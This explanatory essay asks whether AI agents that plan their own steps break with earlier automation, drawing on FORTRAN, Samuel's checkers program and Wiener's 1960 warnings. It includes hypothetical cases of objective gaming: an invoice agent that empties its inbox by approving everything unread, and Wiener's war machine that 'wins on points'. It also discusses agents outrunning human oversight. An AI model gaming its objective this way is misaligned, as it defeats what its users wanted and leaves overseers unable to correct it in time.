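# Does software that generates its own instructions break with earlier automation?

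## What it means for software to generate its own instructions

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do. For most of its history, a person worked out the steps and a machine carried them out. People punched the cards that controlled looms, for example, and later wrote payroll programs. In late 2024, companies began to market a different kind of software as AI agents. An AI agent contains a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. The agent takes a goal from its user and produces its own sequence of steps towards that goal. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether this changes how automation affects jobs, growth and safety, or continues earlier automation with better technology. Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for software to produce its own steps.

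### One job done three ways

A company might receive several hundred supplier invoices a week by email. Somebody has to match each one to a purchase order, send it to the right department for approval and flag anything odd.

The company could use a fixed script. A programmer consults the accounts clerk and writes rules: if the sender is on the supplier list and the total is under £5,000, forward the invoice to the department named on the order; otherwise, put it in the clerk's queue. The programmer writes every step, including the branches, perhaps months before any particular invoice arrives.

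Or it could use a workflow, in which the programmer still lays out the steps: extract the text, use a language model to identify which of six departments the invoice concerns, look up the order, and send the invoice on. The model handles a step that is hard to write as rules, such as recognising that "quarterly descaling, boilers 2 to 4" belongs to facilities. Its answer determines which of six routes the invoice takes, all of which the programmer defined in advance.

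With an agent, the company gives the model a one-sentence instruction and access to the mailbox and the accounts system. The model produces a step, ordinary code executes it, and the result goes back into the model, which produces the next step. When an invoice does not match its purchase order, the agent might search the mailbox, find a message from March about a price rise, attach it to the record and approve the payment. The model produces that sequence while the software is running, rather than following one that someone wrote in advance.

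All three arrangements are programs, sets of instructions that a computer executes. The script consists of pre-specified instructions, which a person wrote before the machine ran, including every rule for choosing between steps. Tuesday's detour is a generated plan, a sequence of steps that the software worked out itself while pursuing a goal. The workflow and the agent may well contain the same learned system, software whose behaviour comes from parameters (numbers that training fits to data or experience) rather than from rules that a person wrote. Learning alone does not make an agent, because in a workflow the learned system fills in steps of a path that people fixed in advance, while in an agent it chooses the next step and acts through tools until its own output marks the task as done.

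An objective is the goal, score or reward used to select a system's steps, in training or in use. A specification states what a program must achieve without prescribing the steps. For example, it might require that every invoice reach the department that ordered the goods and that no supplier be paid twice. Verification means checking steps or results against the specification, by proof, test or inspection. A system can meet its objective without meeting the specification. If the company tells its agent to empty the inbox by Friday, the agent could do so by approving everything without reading it, which would violate the specification.

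### Where a workflow ends and an agent begins

The programmer Simon Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that "agent" has many possible definitions and that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares theirs. He was praising a December 2024 post of the same title, from the AI company Anthropic, as an exception. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, is the source of the distinction drawn above between workflows and agents. Predefined code paths direct the models in a workflow, while the model in an agent directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound from one step to the next.

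The distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic's list of workflows includes one in which a central model breaks a job into subtasks, assigns them to other models and combines the results. The subtasks depend on the input, as when a software change turns out to need edits in several files. The model therefore supplies much of the plan within an outline fixed by the programmer.

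A graded scale handles such cases better. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels by how much a model's output controls the flow of the program around it. This report added the invoice examples in the table to illustrate those levels.

| Level | What the model's output controls | In the invoice office | What people still control |
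|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Summarises an invoice for the clerk | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Picks one of six departments | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Chooses a search and its search terms | Which functions run at all |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | Tuesday's detour | Which functions exist |
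| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a program to reconcile a year of accounts | Nothing, on this scale |

At the four lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can reach, so they can block communication with third parties, for example. An agent at the top level can write and run new code, which can create security breaches that no developer foresaw. This is a large part of why Mitchell and colleagues oppose building such agents.

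*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) proposes four features that together make a system more agentic. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained for a quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead. The paper's example is a literature review. A user with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and compiles the document, while a more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic.

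The four features also distinguish working without an operator from having agency, although the word "autonomous" is used for both. Many factory robots work for long periods with no operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues class them as autonomous without agency. Similarly, the invoice script can run unattended for years without taking a step that its programmer did not write.

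Greta Timaite and Castelle object to scales of this sort in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they treat agency as something that people attribute to one another, and sometimes to software, in particular social settings, rather than as a quantity inside a machine. They also suspect that companies have a motive for calling their models agents, since persuading the public of this may shift blame from the company to the model. Chan and colleagues had tried to address the concern about blame in advance by comparing developers and companies to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Timaite and Castelle may well be right about the word "agency", but whether anyone had written down Tuesday's detour before Tuesday has a definite answer that does not depend on what people attribute to the software.

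### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The idea that a computing machine cannot go beyond its instructions is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She likened it to an automatic loom, writing that it "weaves algebraical patterns just as the Jacquard-loom weaves flowers and leaves" (quoted in *Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 notes*, 2003). She also wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

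Lovelace meant that somebody had to know the series of operations beforehand, but not the results. Her main example was a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. Twenty-five operation cards were enough to compute as many of the numbers as anyone liked, and at certain points the engine would take one of two courses depending on the last result.

Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician, replied to Lovelace in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He wrote that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted that this was partly because he calculated carelessly, but he also thought critics wrongly assumed that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He was right about this, but it does little to refute Lovelace, who had already allowed for results that nobody had worked out. Turing also pointed out that the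 Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if some machine could learn, the engine could imitate it, given enough storage and speed. Lovelace had no evidence in her day that such a machine was possible.

Turing also discussed learning machines. He imagined a simple "child" program that a teacher trains, partly through reward and punishment signals, with a reward making the events that led to it more likely to recur. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and illustrated searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or try numbers at random until reaching the answer, 81. Whoever sets the puzzle has to define success and supply a way of searching, but need not know the answer in advance. A learning machine searches for a way of behaving, and Turing thought its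 teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only less ambitious rules with temporary validity, while the underlying rules stay the same, and he drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Lovelace's remark therefore still holds for the learning procedure, which a person knew how to order, but it is harder to defend for the behaviour that the procedure produces. People who see continuity in automation can point to the procedure, and people who see a break can point to the behaviour, without either side misreading Turing.

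### How much guidance remains

Descriptions of agents as working "without human guidance" leave out most of what people contribute. People wrote most of the text used to train language models, and developers chose which of it to use. People also set an agent's objective and grant its permissions. The invoice agent, for example, can approve a payment only because the company gave it access to the accounts system. Anthropic says that an agent starts with a command from a person or a discussion with one, may pause at checkpoints for feedback, and often has a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps.

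An agent's tools matter more than one might expect. When Anthropic built an agent to fix faults in software, its developers spent more time on the tools than on the overall written instructions. After the agent moved to another folder, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. They did not choose the agent's steps, but their change ruled out a whole class of bad ones.

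How much guidance remains is therefore partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this by varying only the autonomy of an imaginary agent, across five levels. The model, tools and environment stay the same, as does the request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared. The invoice agent could likewise ask the clerk before every payment, only before payments above £5,000, or never. European Union law's definition of an AI system also allows for varying levels of autonomy.

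*Defining AI Agents*, a compendium from September 2026, treats fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. Whether this is right depends on the definition. In the table, Mitchell and colleagues describe their top level as writing and running new code, which coding agents already do. Elsewhere, their paper uses stricter wording that refers to code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents don't meet that definition because, at least by design, they work within limits that people set.

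### Three claims about a break

A qualitative break is a change that makes a rule drawn from earlier automation fail, not just a larger or faster effect of a familiar kind. There are at least three such rules, so people who call agents something new may be making any of at least three claims.

The technical claim is about where a program's steps come from. Under Lovelace's old rule, somebody knew the series of operations before the machine ran. The agent's detour on Tuesday is an exception to that rule, though it is debatable whether agents were the first exception or just a conspicuous one.

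Earlier office automation mostly took over tasks that explicit rules can fully describe, which labour economists call routine, while new tasks arose for which employers needed people. Economists call the loss of tasks to machines displacement and the arrival of new ones reinstatement. Software that generates its own instructions would break with this economic pattern if it took over tasks nobody could write down as rules, or if new tasks for people stopped arising.

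The safety claim is about how people can check what the software does. An auditor can read the invoice script and know what it will do with any invoice. An agent has no list of steps to read in advance, so people have to check its permissions and test record beforehand and its results afterwards. Sometimes that is enough. Anthropic considers coding a good field for agents because automated tests can verify the code, although it still regards human review as crucial. Those tests can catch errors before anyone uses the code, but checking a payment after it has left the bank is too late to prevent a mistake. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, whereas an agent can do the harm directly, for example by hacking a website. When no person has to act, there is one less chance to notice a problem before it causes harm.

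One of these claims can be true without the others. An ordinary script can eliminate every job in an accounts department without being technically new. An agent that replaces a script may change where the steps come from without affecting any jobs. If the agent only drafts entries and a clerk approves each one before it takes effect, the steps come from a new source, but the old method of checking still works. Anyone who argues that past experience of automation and employment is no guide because software now plans for itself needs a further premise about jobs.

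Evidence for any of the claims has to come from particular systems. Five questions help find it, and they apply to both a 1950s compiler and a 2026 agent.

1. Who chose the steps? A programmer may have written them all, or written a procedure for searching among them, or left them to a model while it ran.
2. Who set the objective, and did it match what people actually wanted?
3. Could anyone check the steps before they ran? If not, what did people check, and did they do it early enough to matter?
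4. What happened to the people who used to do the work? Some may have lost it, and others may have moved to new tasks that the machine created.
5. How did it fail? A wrong instruction that someone could have found by reading the program calls for a different remedy from a harmful step that nobody had written.

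## Compilers in the 1950s

In the early 1950s, programmers used the phrase "automatic programming" for software that took over part of their work. Most of them wrote in machine language, the numeric codes that a particular computer executes, or in assembly language, which gives those codes short names. An instruction might add two numbers or copy one into memory, so a modest calculation could need hundreds of instructions. Much of this software did very little. John Backus (1978), in *Transcript of Presentation*, recalled systems whose main achievement was to let programmers type decimal numbers or refer to a place in memory by name.

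Other systems were more ambitious. Grace Hopper's A-2, for the UNIVAC computer, put programs together largely from a library of ready-made routines. A compiler translates statements from one language into another, usually into instructions that a machine can execute. By 1953, Laning and Zierler had one working at MIT that accepted algebraic formulas. Backus (1981) writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that the early systems made computers run five or ten times slower, and programmers concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming. Enthusiasts made them warier by crediting these systems with an almost human understanding of what users needed, when the systems were often awkward tools for clerical tasks.

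Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager at IBM in late 1953, and cost was one of his main reasons. Programming and debugging could account for three-quarters of the cost of running a computer centre, because the programmers usually cost at least as much as the computer and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. The concern was widespread, and Benington, in *Production of Large Computer Programs*, recalled that the common goal at a June 1956 symposium was to produce instructions for less than a dollar a line. IBM released FORTRAN for its 704 computer in April 1957, after about 18 person-years of work.

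### One formula, compiled

Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, began their examples with a formula for one solution of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. The programmer types it as a single statement:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

One asterisk means multiplication, two asterisks raise a number to a power, and SQRTF is a ready-made square-root routine. The table shows simplified machine steps and their results for A = 2, B = −10 and C = 8.

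| Step | Machine operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divide B by 2 and store the answer | −5 |
| 2 | Multiply A by C and store the answer | 16 |
| 3 | Multiply the answer from step 1 by itself | 25 |
| 4 | Subtract the answer from step 2 | 9 |
| 5 | Run the square-root routine | 3 |
| 6 | Subtract the answer from step 1 | 8 |
| 7 | Divide by A | 4 |
| 8 | Store the answer as ROOT | 4 |

The programmer wrote B/2 twice, but the compiled program computes it once. It also squares the number by multiplying, because the general routine for powers takes longer. If the programmer had typed 2.01 instead of 2, the compiler would have had to use that routine. From step 4 onwards, each step works on the answer that the previous one left in the accumulator, the part of the processor where the 704 did its arithmetic. The compiler looked for sequences like this because they avoid storing a number and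 fetching it straight back.

The compiler had to do much more work for loops. Suppose the programmer wants to solve a thousand such equations, with the coefficients in three lists. A DO statement repeats the formula for each entry, and the compiler has to add instructions that find the next entry, count the repetitions and stop at the end. The 704 had three index registers, small stores inside the processor that kept track of positions in a list, but a long program might need many more. So the compiler first produced a program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. It then estimated how often each part would run by simulating the program, using random numbers to choose between branches. Finally, it changed the program to use the three real registers, putting most of the extra loading and storing in the parts that would seldom run.

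The programmer still chose the method. This formula, for example, gives poor results when B is positive and very large compared with A and C, because step 6 then subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses most of the accurate digits. A good programmer would use a different formula in that case, but the compiler would translate whichever formula the programmer wrote.

Nobody wrote the eight steps, so FORTRAN already fit poorly with Lovelace's rule that somebody knows the series of operations before the machine runs. But people wrote the compiler's roughly 25,000 instructions, including every rule for turning formulas into steps. Unlike Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the same decade, the compiler did not learn from experience. Its output still surprised the group that wrote it. Backus recalled in his 1978 talk that some of the code differed so much from the original statements that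 the group suspected an error, and only careful study showed that it was correct. Anyone patient enough could study the output before running a program, because the compiler could also produce it in a readable symbolic form.

### What FORTRAN saved

The FORTRAN group wanted to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been. In its 1954 report to customers, the group had suggested that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called this hopelessly optimistic.

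Backus and colleagues described a programmer who took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The 704 compiled these into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The results were wrong, so he studied them, traced the mistake to one of his own statements, corrected it and recompiled the program. He estimated that coding by hand would have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. The group warned that a single example chosen by a system's developers is seldom a good measure. This one looks favourable, at about 21 instructions per statement, compared with about 4 to 20 in the first FORTRAN jobs and an average of 7 by 1958.

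The Service Bureau Corporation, which did a lot of contract programming, had better evidence because it kept careful cost records. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that each debugged instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with symbolic machine language. Programs for the same job were about the same length either way, so a whole program also cost about a quarter as much, a saving a little short of the group's target. However, the company was comparing different jobs, and its programmers may have used FORTRAN for the work it suited best.

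There is less evidence on speed. Backus wrote that compiled programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones, but he relied on users' experience and gave no timings. FORTRAN's adoption offers some indirect support. Backus's group had feared that programmers would reject it if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones. In April 1958, a year after its release, over half of the 26 computer centres in a survey were using it for more than half of their problems.

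These surveys suggest that the work changed, but they cannot show whether anyone lost a job because they counted computers and instructions rather than programmers. People with no programming experience could learn FORTRAN in one to three days, and Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, credit it with dramatically increasing the number of scientists who could use a computer without hiring a programmer. On its own, that would have reduced demand for programmers.

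But cheaper programming also made larger programs worth attempting. In 1958 two researchers at IBM were using FORTRAN to write a program that would prove theorems in geometry. They expected it to need 3,000 to 4,800 statements and about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people working on such programs told Backus that the task would be virtually impossible if they also had to deal with machine code. Rich and Waters expected later tools to have a similar effect, because people want much more software when it gets cheaper. In economists' terms, FORTRAN displaced some coding by hand and helped create new programming tasks. It is hard to say how much of the later demand for programmers was due to FORTRAN, since computers were also getting cheaper.

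### The case for continuity

People who see coding agents as the latest kind of compiler can cite an argument that the software engineer David Parnas made in 1985. He was explaining why he doubted that anyone could build reliable software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed American missile defence system. Some hoped that people would write a specification and a computer would find a program to meet it. Parnas had heard such claims throughout his career. In a 1940s paper, "automatic programming" meant an assembler, which let a programmer write a short code such as CLA while the computer punched the right holes in a paper tape. Later it meant FORTRAN and similar languages. Parnas concluded that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

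Rich and Waters tell much the same history but are more sympathetic to the term "automatic programming." They think it suited assemblers and compilers when these were new, although by 1992 nobody would have used it for either. They also say FORTRAN was arguably a greater step forward than anything since. If they are right that people stop using the term for tools that have become familiar, today's coding agents may seem like ordinary programming tools in twenty years.

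Fred Brooks had a different reason for expecting continuity. His 1986 paper *No Silver Bullet* divided the difficulties of software into essence, which is inherent in software, and accidents, which accompanied its production at the time but were not inherent. The essence is a set of interlocking concepts, such as what data a program holds, how the items relate and what the program does with them. Brooks thought specifying, designing and testing these concepts was the hard part, and expressing them in a programming language was comparatively easy. FORTRAN removed much of the accidental difficulty, but it did not help anyone decide which equations to solve. Similarly, a company that hands its invoices to an agent still has to work out what counts as an odd invoice.

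Parnas acknowledged that his argument applies mainly to specifications that describe an algorithm, a step-by-step method for getting a result. Writing one of those is already programming. He did not expect a drastic improvement in reliability unless programmers moved to specifications that leave the method out. He doubted that this would be practical for systems with tight deadlines, because programs generated from such specifications were usually very inefficient. He also noted that people make mistakes in writing these specifications. Requests to coding agents often describe a result and leave the method to the model, so the history of assemblers and compilers is a weaker guide to that kind of request.

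### Preserving meaning

A compiler has to preserve the meaning of its source, the program that the programmer wrote. FORTRAN sometimes altered formulas radically but, as Backus put it, "of course without changing their meaning". The eight steps for the quadratic equation are correct if they produce the value that the formula defines, and anyone can check this by hand. Computers round their results, so a different order of operations can change the last digit, but otherwise the source determines the right answer.

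The source program also helps to establish whether an error came from the programmer or the compiler, because it specifies what the compiled program should do. When the 47-statement program gave wrong results, the error was in one of the programmer's statements. In other cases the compiler was at fault, and for much of 1957 customers sent IBM a stream of telegrams, letters and phone calls about its bugs.

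Randomness does not by itself distinguish a language model from a compiler. A language model may write different programs in response to the same request, but the FORTRAN compiler used random numbers too. With different numbers, it might have assigned the index registers differently and produced a slightly slower program that still gave the same results.

A request in plain English does not fix a meaning in this way. Rich and Waters give the example of a short function that looks for an octal (base 8) number in a piece of text. If the text contains only an octal number, with or without blanks around it, the function returns the number's decimal value. Otherwise, it returns −1. This description leaves open whether the number can have a minus sign, and what should happen if the number is too big for the computer to represent. Given the text "−7", one programmer's function might treat it as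 invalid and return −1, while another's might return −7, and each programmer could defend the result by pointing to the description.

The FORTRAN compiler chose among programs that would all give the same answer, whereas a model given the octal request has to choose among programs that give different answers. Nobody can tell from the request which of them is wrong.

People who call English the next programming language can reply that human programmers have always worked from incomplete requests. Rich and Waters argue that even the requirements for a cash machine could never be complete, since they would have to cover every screen layout, every possible error and the risk of fraud by the bank's own staff. Such projects work because the programmer tries in good faith to fill the gaps sensibly. English also has thousands of words that both sides already understand, and it lets people start with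 a description that is almost right and improve it as they go. On this view, the meaning comes from the whole exchange, including the user's corrections to early versions. The user is still programming, because somebody has to write the requests carefully, debug them and keep them up to date. Rich and Waters make the same point about spreadsheets, which let people manage without programmers by doing the programming themselves.

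In 1992 they thought that conversation in natural language was far beyond the abilities of AI. Language models can now hold such conversations, but requests in English are no more complete than before.

The reply is good on the programmer's work but weaker on checking. Users can correct the treatment of minus signs only if they notice there was a choice, and a test will reveal the problem only if somebody thinks to try "−7". This is why Rich and Waters wanted automatic programming systems to explain the assumptions they had added to a request, so that users could debug those as well. The code a model writes has a fixed meaning, which a compiler will preserve, but the compiler does not check whether the code does what the user wanted. Somebody has to compare the two, and the user may never have written down the relevant part of what they wanted.

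Brooks's distinction can also support the view that something has changed. If the hard part of software is deciding what it should do, a model that determines how to treat "−7" without the user's input has taken over a small part of that work. FORTRAN left such decisions to the programmer.

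## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Wiener

The IBM 704, for which Backus's group wrote FORTRAN, also ran one of the first programs that improved with experience. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote it in his spare time to play checkers. He had a program playing by 1952 and a version that learned by 1955, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. Like Backus, he wanted to reduce the time and money spent on programming. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) complained that programmers had to specify methods "in minute and exact detail", and he hoped that programs able to learn would eventually make much of this work unnecessary.

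### How the program chose a move

In checkers, each player captures pieces by jumping over them, a piece that reaches the far side becomes a more powerful king, and a player who cannot move loses. No computer could examine every possible game. Samuel estimated that doing so would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second.

The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead. It listed its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own next moves. It usually stopped at three moves, counting both sides, but continued for up to 20 when a capture was pending, because scoring the board halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading.

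The program then scored each position at the end of the search with a weighted sum. Each term measured how far the machine was ahead or behind in one respect, such as pieces, available moves or control of the centre, and each weight reflected the term's importance. A positive total favoured the machine.

The opponent would try to keep the machine from reaching the position with the highest score. The program therefore worked backwards from the scored positions, assuming that the machine would always choose the highest score available and the opponent the lowest. This procedure is known as minimax. The table shows part of an example from Samuel's paper, where A and B are two of the machine's possible moves.

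| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Scores the machine can reach next | Best of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3, +7 | +7 |
| A | A2 | +15, −5 | +15 |
| B | B1 | −10, −20 | −10 |
| B | B2 | −70, −100 | −70 |

The highest score in the table is +15, but if the program made move A, the opponent would reply with A1 and limit the program to +7. If it made move B, the opponent would reply with B2 and leave it with −70. The program therefore chooses A.

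### Two ways of learning

Samuel called the simpler method rote learning. The program stored positions from its games on magnetic tape, along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. If it later looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score already took account of three further moves, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. It stored the improved score too, so later games could build on it.

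Samuel had to reduce the value of a win slightly for each move needed to reach it. Two kings can beat one from almost any position, so without this adjustment every move looked equally good and the program could move aimlessly without winning. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated that improving the middle game significantly would take at least 20 times as many positions.

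The other method adjusted the weights. Besides piece advantage, the sum had 16 terms at a time, which the program selected from 38 that Samuel supplied. If a term repeatedly proved the least useful, the program replaced it with one from the unused terms. Samuel had two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta's stayed fixed. In the first tests, Beta adopted Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won. After Alpha lost about three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments had led to a dead end.

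To adjust its weights, Alpha needed a way to tell whether a score had been right, but the only measure available was the scoring sum it was supposed to improve. Samuel got round this by using the search, because the further ahead the program looks, the less the exact weights matter. At each turn, Alpha compared its score for the previous position with the score that looking ahead gave the current one. Samuel called the difference delta. A large delta meant that the game was going much better or worse than the earlier score had indicated.

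This example uses invented figures and two adjustable terms, mobility with a weight of 8 and centre control with a weight of 2. Both sides have the same number of pieces. The machine is ahead by 2 on mobility and behind by 3 on centre control, so the position scores (8 × 2) − (2 × 3) = 10. One turn later, looking ahead gives a score of −4. Delta is therefore −14, and the earlier position was probably worse than its score suggested.

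For each term, the program keeps a running figure between −1 and +1 for how often the term has pointed in the same direction as delta. Early in learning, each surprise moves this figure a sixteenth of the way towards +1 if the two agree, or towards −1 if they disagree. Mobility had counted in the machine's favour, so its figure falls, say from 0.42 to 0.33, while centre control had counted against the machine, so its figure rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

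The term with the highest figure gets the maximum weight, here 8. Under the rule in Samuel's paper, another term gets a quarter of that weight if the highest figure is two to three times its own, and half if the highest figure is less than twice its own. In the example, the ratio has dropped from 2.1 to 1.3, so the weight for centre control rises from 2 to 4. With the new weights, the earlier position would have scored 4 instead of 10, which is closer to how things turned out. Samuel wrote the rule for changing weights, but the new weight also depends on what happened in the game.

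### How well it played

Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, though the standard was still modest. In the first series of 28 games with adjustable weights, its play went from extremely poor to what people described as "better-than-average", but the learning was erratic. One problem was that the opponent's bad moves often distorted the learning, because an improvement in position that came only from a blunder still counted in favor of the program's weights.

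Samuel corrected this and several other faults before a second series, in which Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six. After 13 or 14 games, the program detected that many terms had started with the wrong sign, so it had been treating advantages as disadvantages or the reverse. The weights began to settle after about 31 games. This version played a good middle game, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a particular corner.

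The program became famous in 1962 by beating Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes Nealey as the state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the country. But Jonathan Schaeffer, in an account reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, writes that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and that no recognised master had ever won it. By his account, Nealey lost the game through an elementary blunder, and the program later made a blunder that would have let him draw. In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five.

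Stronger players beat the program easily. The world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games he played against it by post in 1965. The following year it lost four more games to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury. Many people nevertheless believed, because of the Nealey game, that computers had solved checkers, and Schaeffer thinks this led researchers to neglect the game for more than 25 years.

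The program's defeats do not show whether it went beyond its instructions. A program can find moves that its author did not foresee and still lose to a champion, and a program that wins every game might be following a list of moves that somebody wrote.

### What stayed fixed

The program could change or discard any adjustable term, but not the term for piece advantage, which Samuel fixed so that having more pieces than the opponent would always count in the machine's favour. He called this choice "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If the term's sign were reversed, the program would learn to play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

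The fixed term also kept Alpha from meeting its objective without learning to play. Alpha's learning rule favours scores that agree from one turn to the next, and a score can do that without measuring anything useful. Samuel's example was a program that counted the squares on the board. The count would never change, so it would satisfy the rule without indicating who was winning. An invoice agent that empties its inbox by approving everything fails in a similar way.

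Samuel also wrote the rules of the game, the search procedure and the list of possible terms into the program. He wanted the program to generate its own terms but had found no satisfactory way to do this. He also could not supply everything that experts knew, because he had tried and failed to define some of their concepts.

During a game, Samuel's program generated a plan for its moves, decades before companies sold AI agents. But it did so on a board of 32 squares, with known rules and no consequences beyond the game.

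### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, thought the program had implications far beyond checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, which people often took to mean that a machine must always remain under human control. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

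Wiener's evidence was that after 10 to 20 hours, IBM's checkers machines could beat the person who had programmed them. Samuel's own figure was slightly lower. Wiener acknowledged that the machines could consider only a rigid set of factors, but he argued that they showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted those factors. He concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their maker.

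Wiener argued that because machines work much faster than people do, people may not understand a machine until it has finished its task, when it is too late to prevent a disaster. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop the car. His argument does not require machines to be more intelligent than people, and he accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, sooner or later.

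An off switch only helps if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener gave the example of locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work well but the patient cannot stand, because the patient can no longer sense the body's position. Similarly, an operator who cannot follow what a machine is doing is able to stop it but lacks the information needed to decide when to do so.

Wiener also worried about the goals people give machines. A factory owner might program a bottle factory for maximum productivity and be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A learning machine for nuclear war would have to train on war games, since nobody could supply enough real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "on points" even if the country did not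 survive. Wiener concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want.

Wiener's concerns about wrong goals and slow human understanding reinforce each other. A wrong goal does less damage if somebody can notice and correct it, and slow understanding matters less if the goal is right. His worst cases combine a wrong goal with an action that is irrevocable or too fast to correct.

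### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his argument. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the phrase "Wiener to the contrary" from the same sentence. Samuel added that any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified.

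Samuel's position is consistent with his paper, even though his program could beat him. The program searched for better weights because he had written a procedure for finding them, and it played for an advantage in pieces because he had fixed the sign of that term. In his view, the tactics and weights that impressed Wiener were subsidiary.

### What counts as "put in"

Wiener and Samuel mostly agreed about what the checkers program did. Both knew that it followed a procedure written by a person, and that the procedure led to play the person could not have come up with himself. They disagreed mainly about what it means to put something into a machine.

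Samuel was right if putting something into a machine means only that the machine's behaviour follows from its program and what happens to it. But this is true of any program that runs correctly, so it tells us little about whether people can foresee or control the results. If putting something in means that somebody knew or chose it beforehand, Wiener was right, because nobody had chosen the weights that Alpha ended up with, some of which had even changed sign. The same distinction arose between Lovelace's remark and Turing's learning machine.

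With the phrase "subsidiary intentions", Samuel treats whatever a programmer specified as something the programmer intended, but his own paper contains a counterexample. If he had reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term by mistake, the program would have learned to throw away its pieces. Every step would have followed from rules he had specified, although he intended none of it. A machine needs no will of its own to produce such a result, and Wiener's bottle factory has none.

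But the checkers program also partly supports Samuel's confidence. He foresaw the dangers of the wrong sign and of the program that counts squares, and built in protection against both. He did not foresee that bad opponents would mislead the program, but he found the problem in testing and corrected it. A careful programmer can therefore catch many such mistakes, if there is time to study the results and try again.

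### Whether understanding comes too late

Samuel's point about intentions does not answer Wiener's argument about timing. Even if every intention in a machine came from its programmer, an operator could learn too late that the programmer had specified the wrong thing. Knowing whose intention it was helps assign responsibility after an accident but does not help anyone stop the machine.

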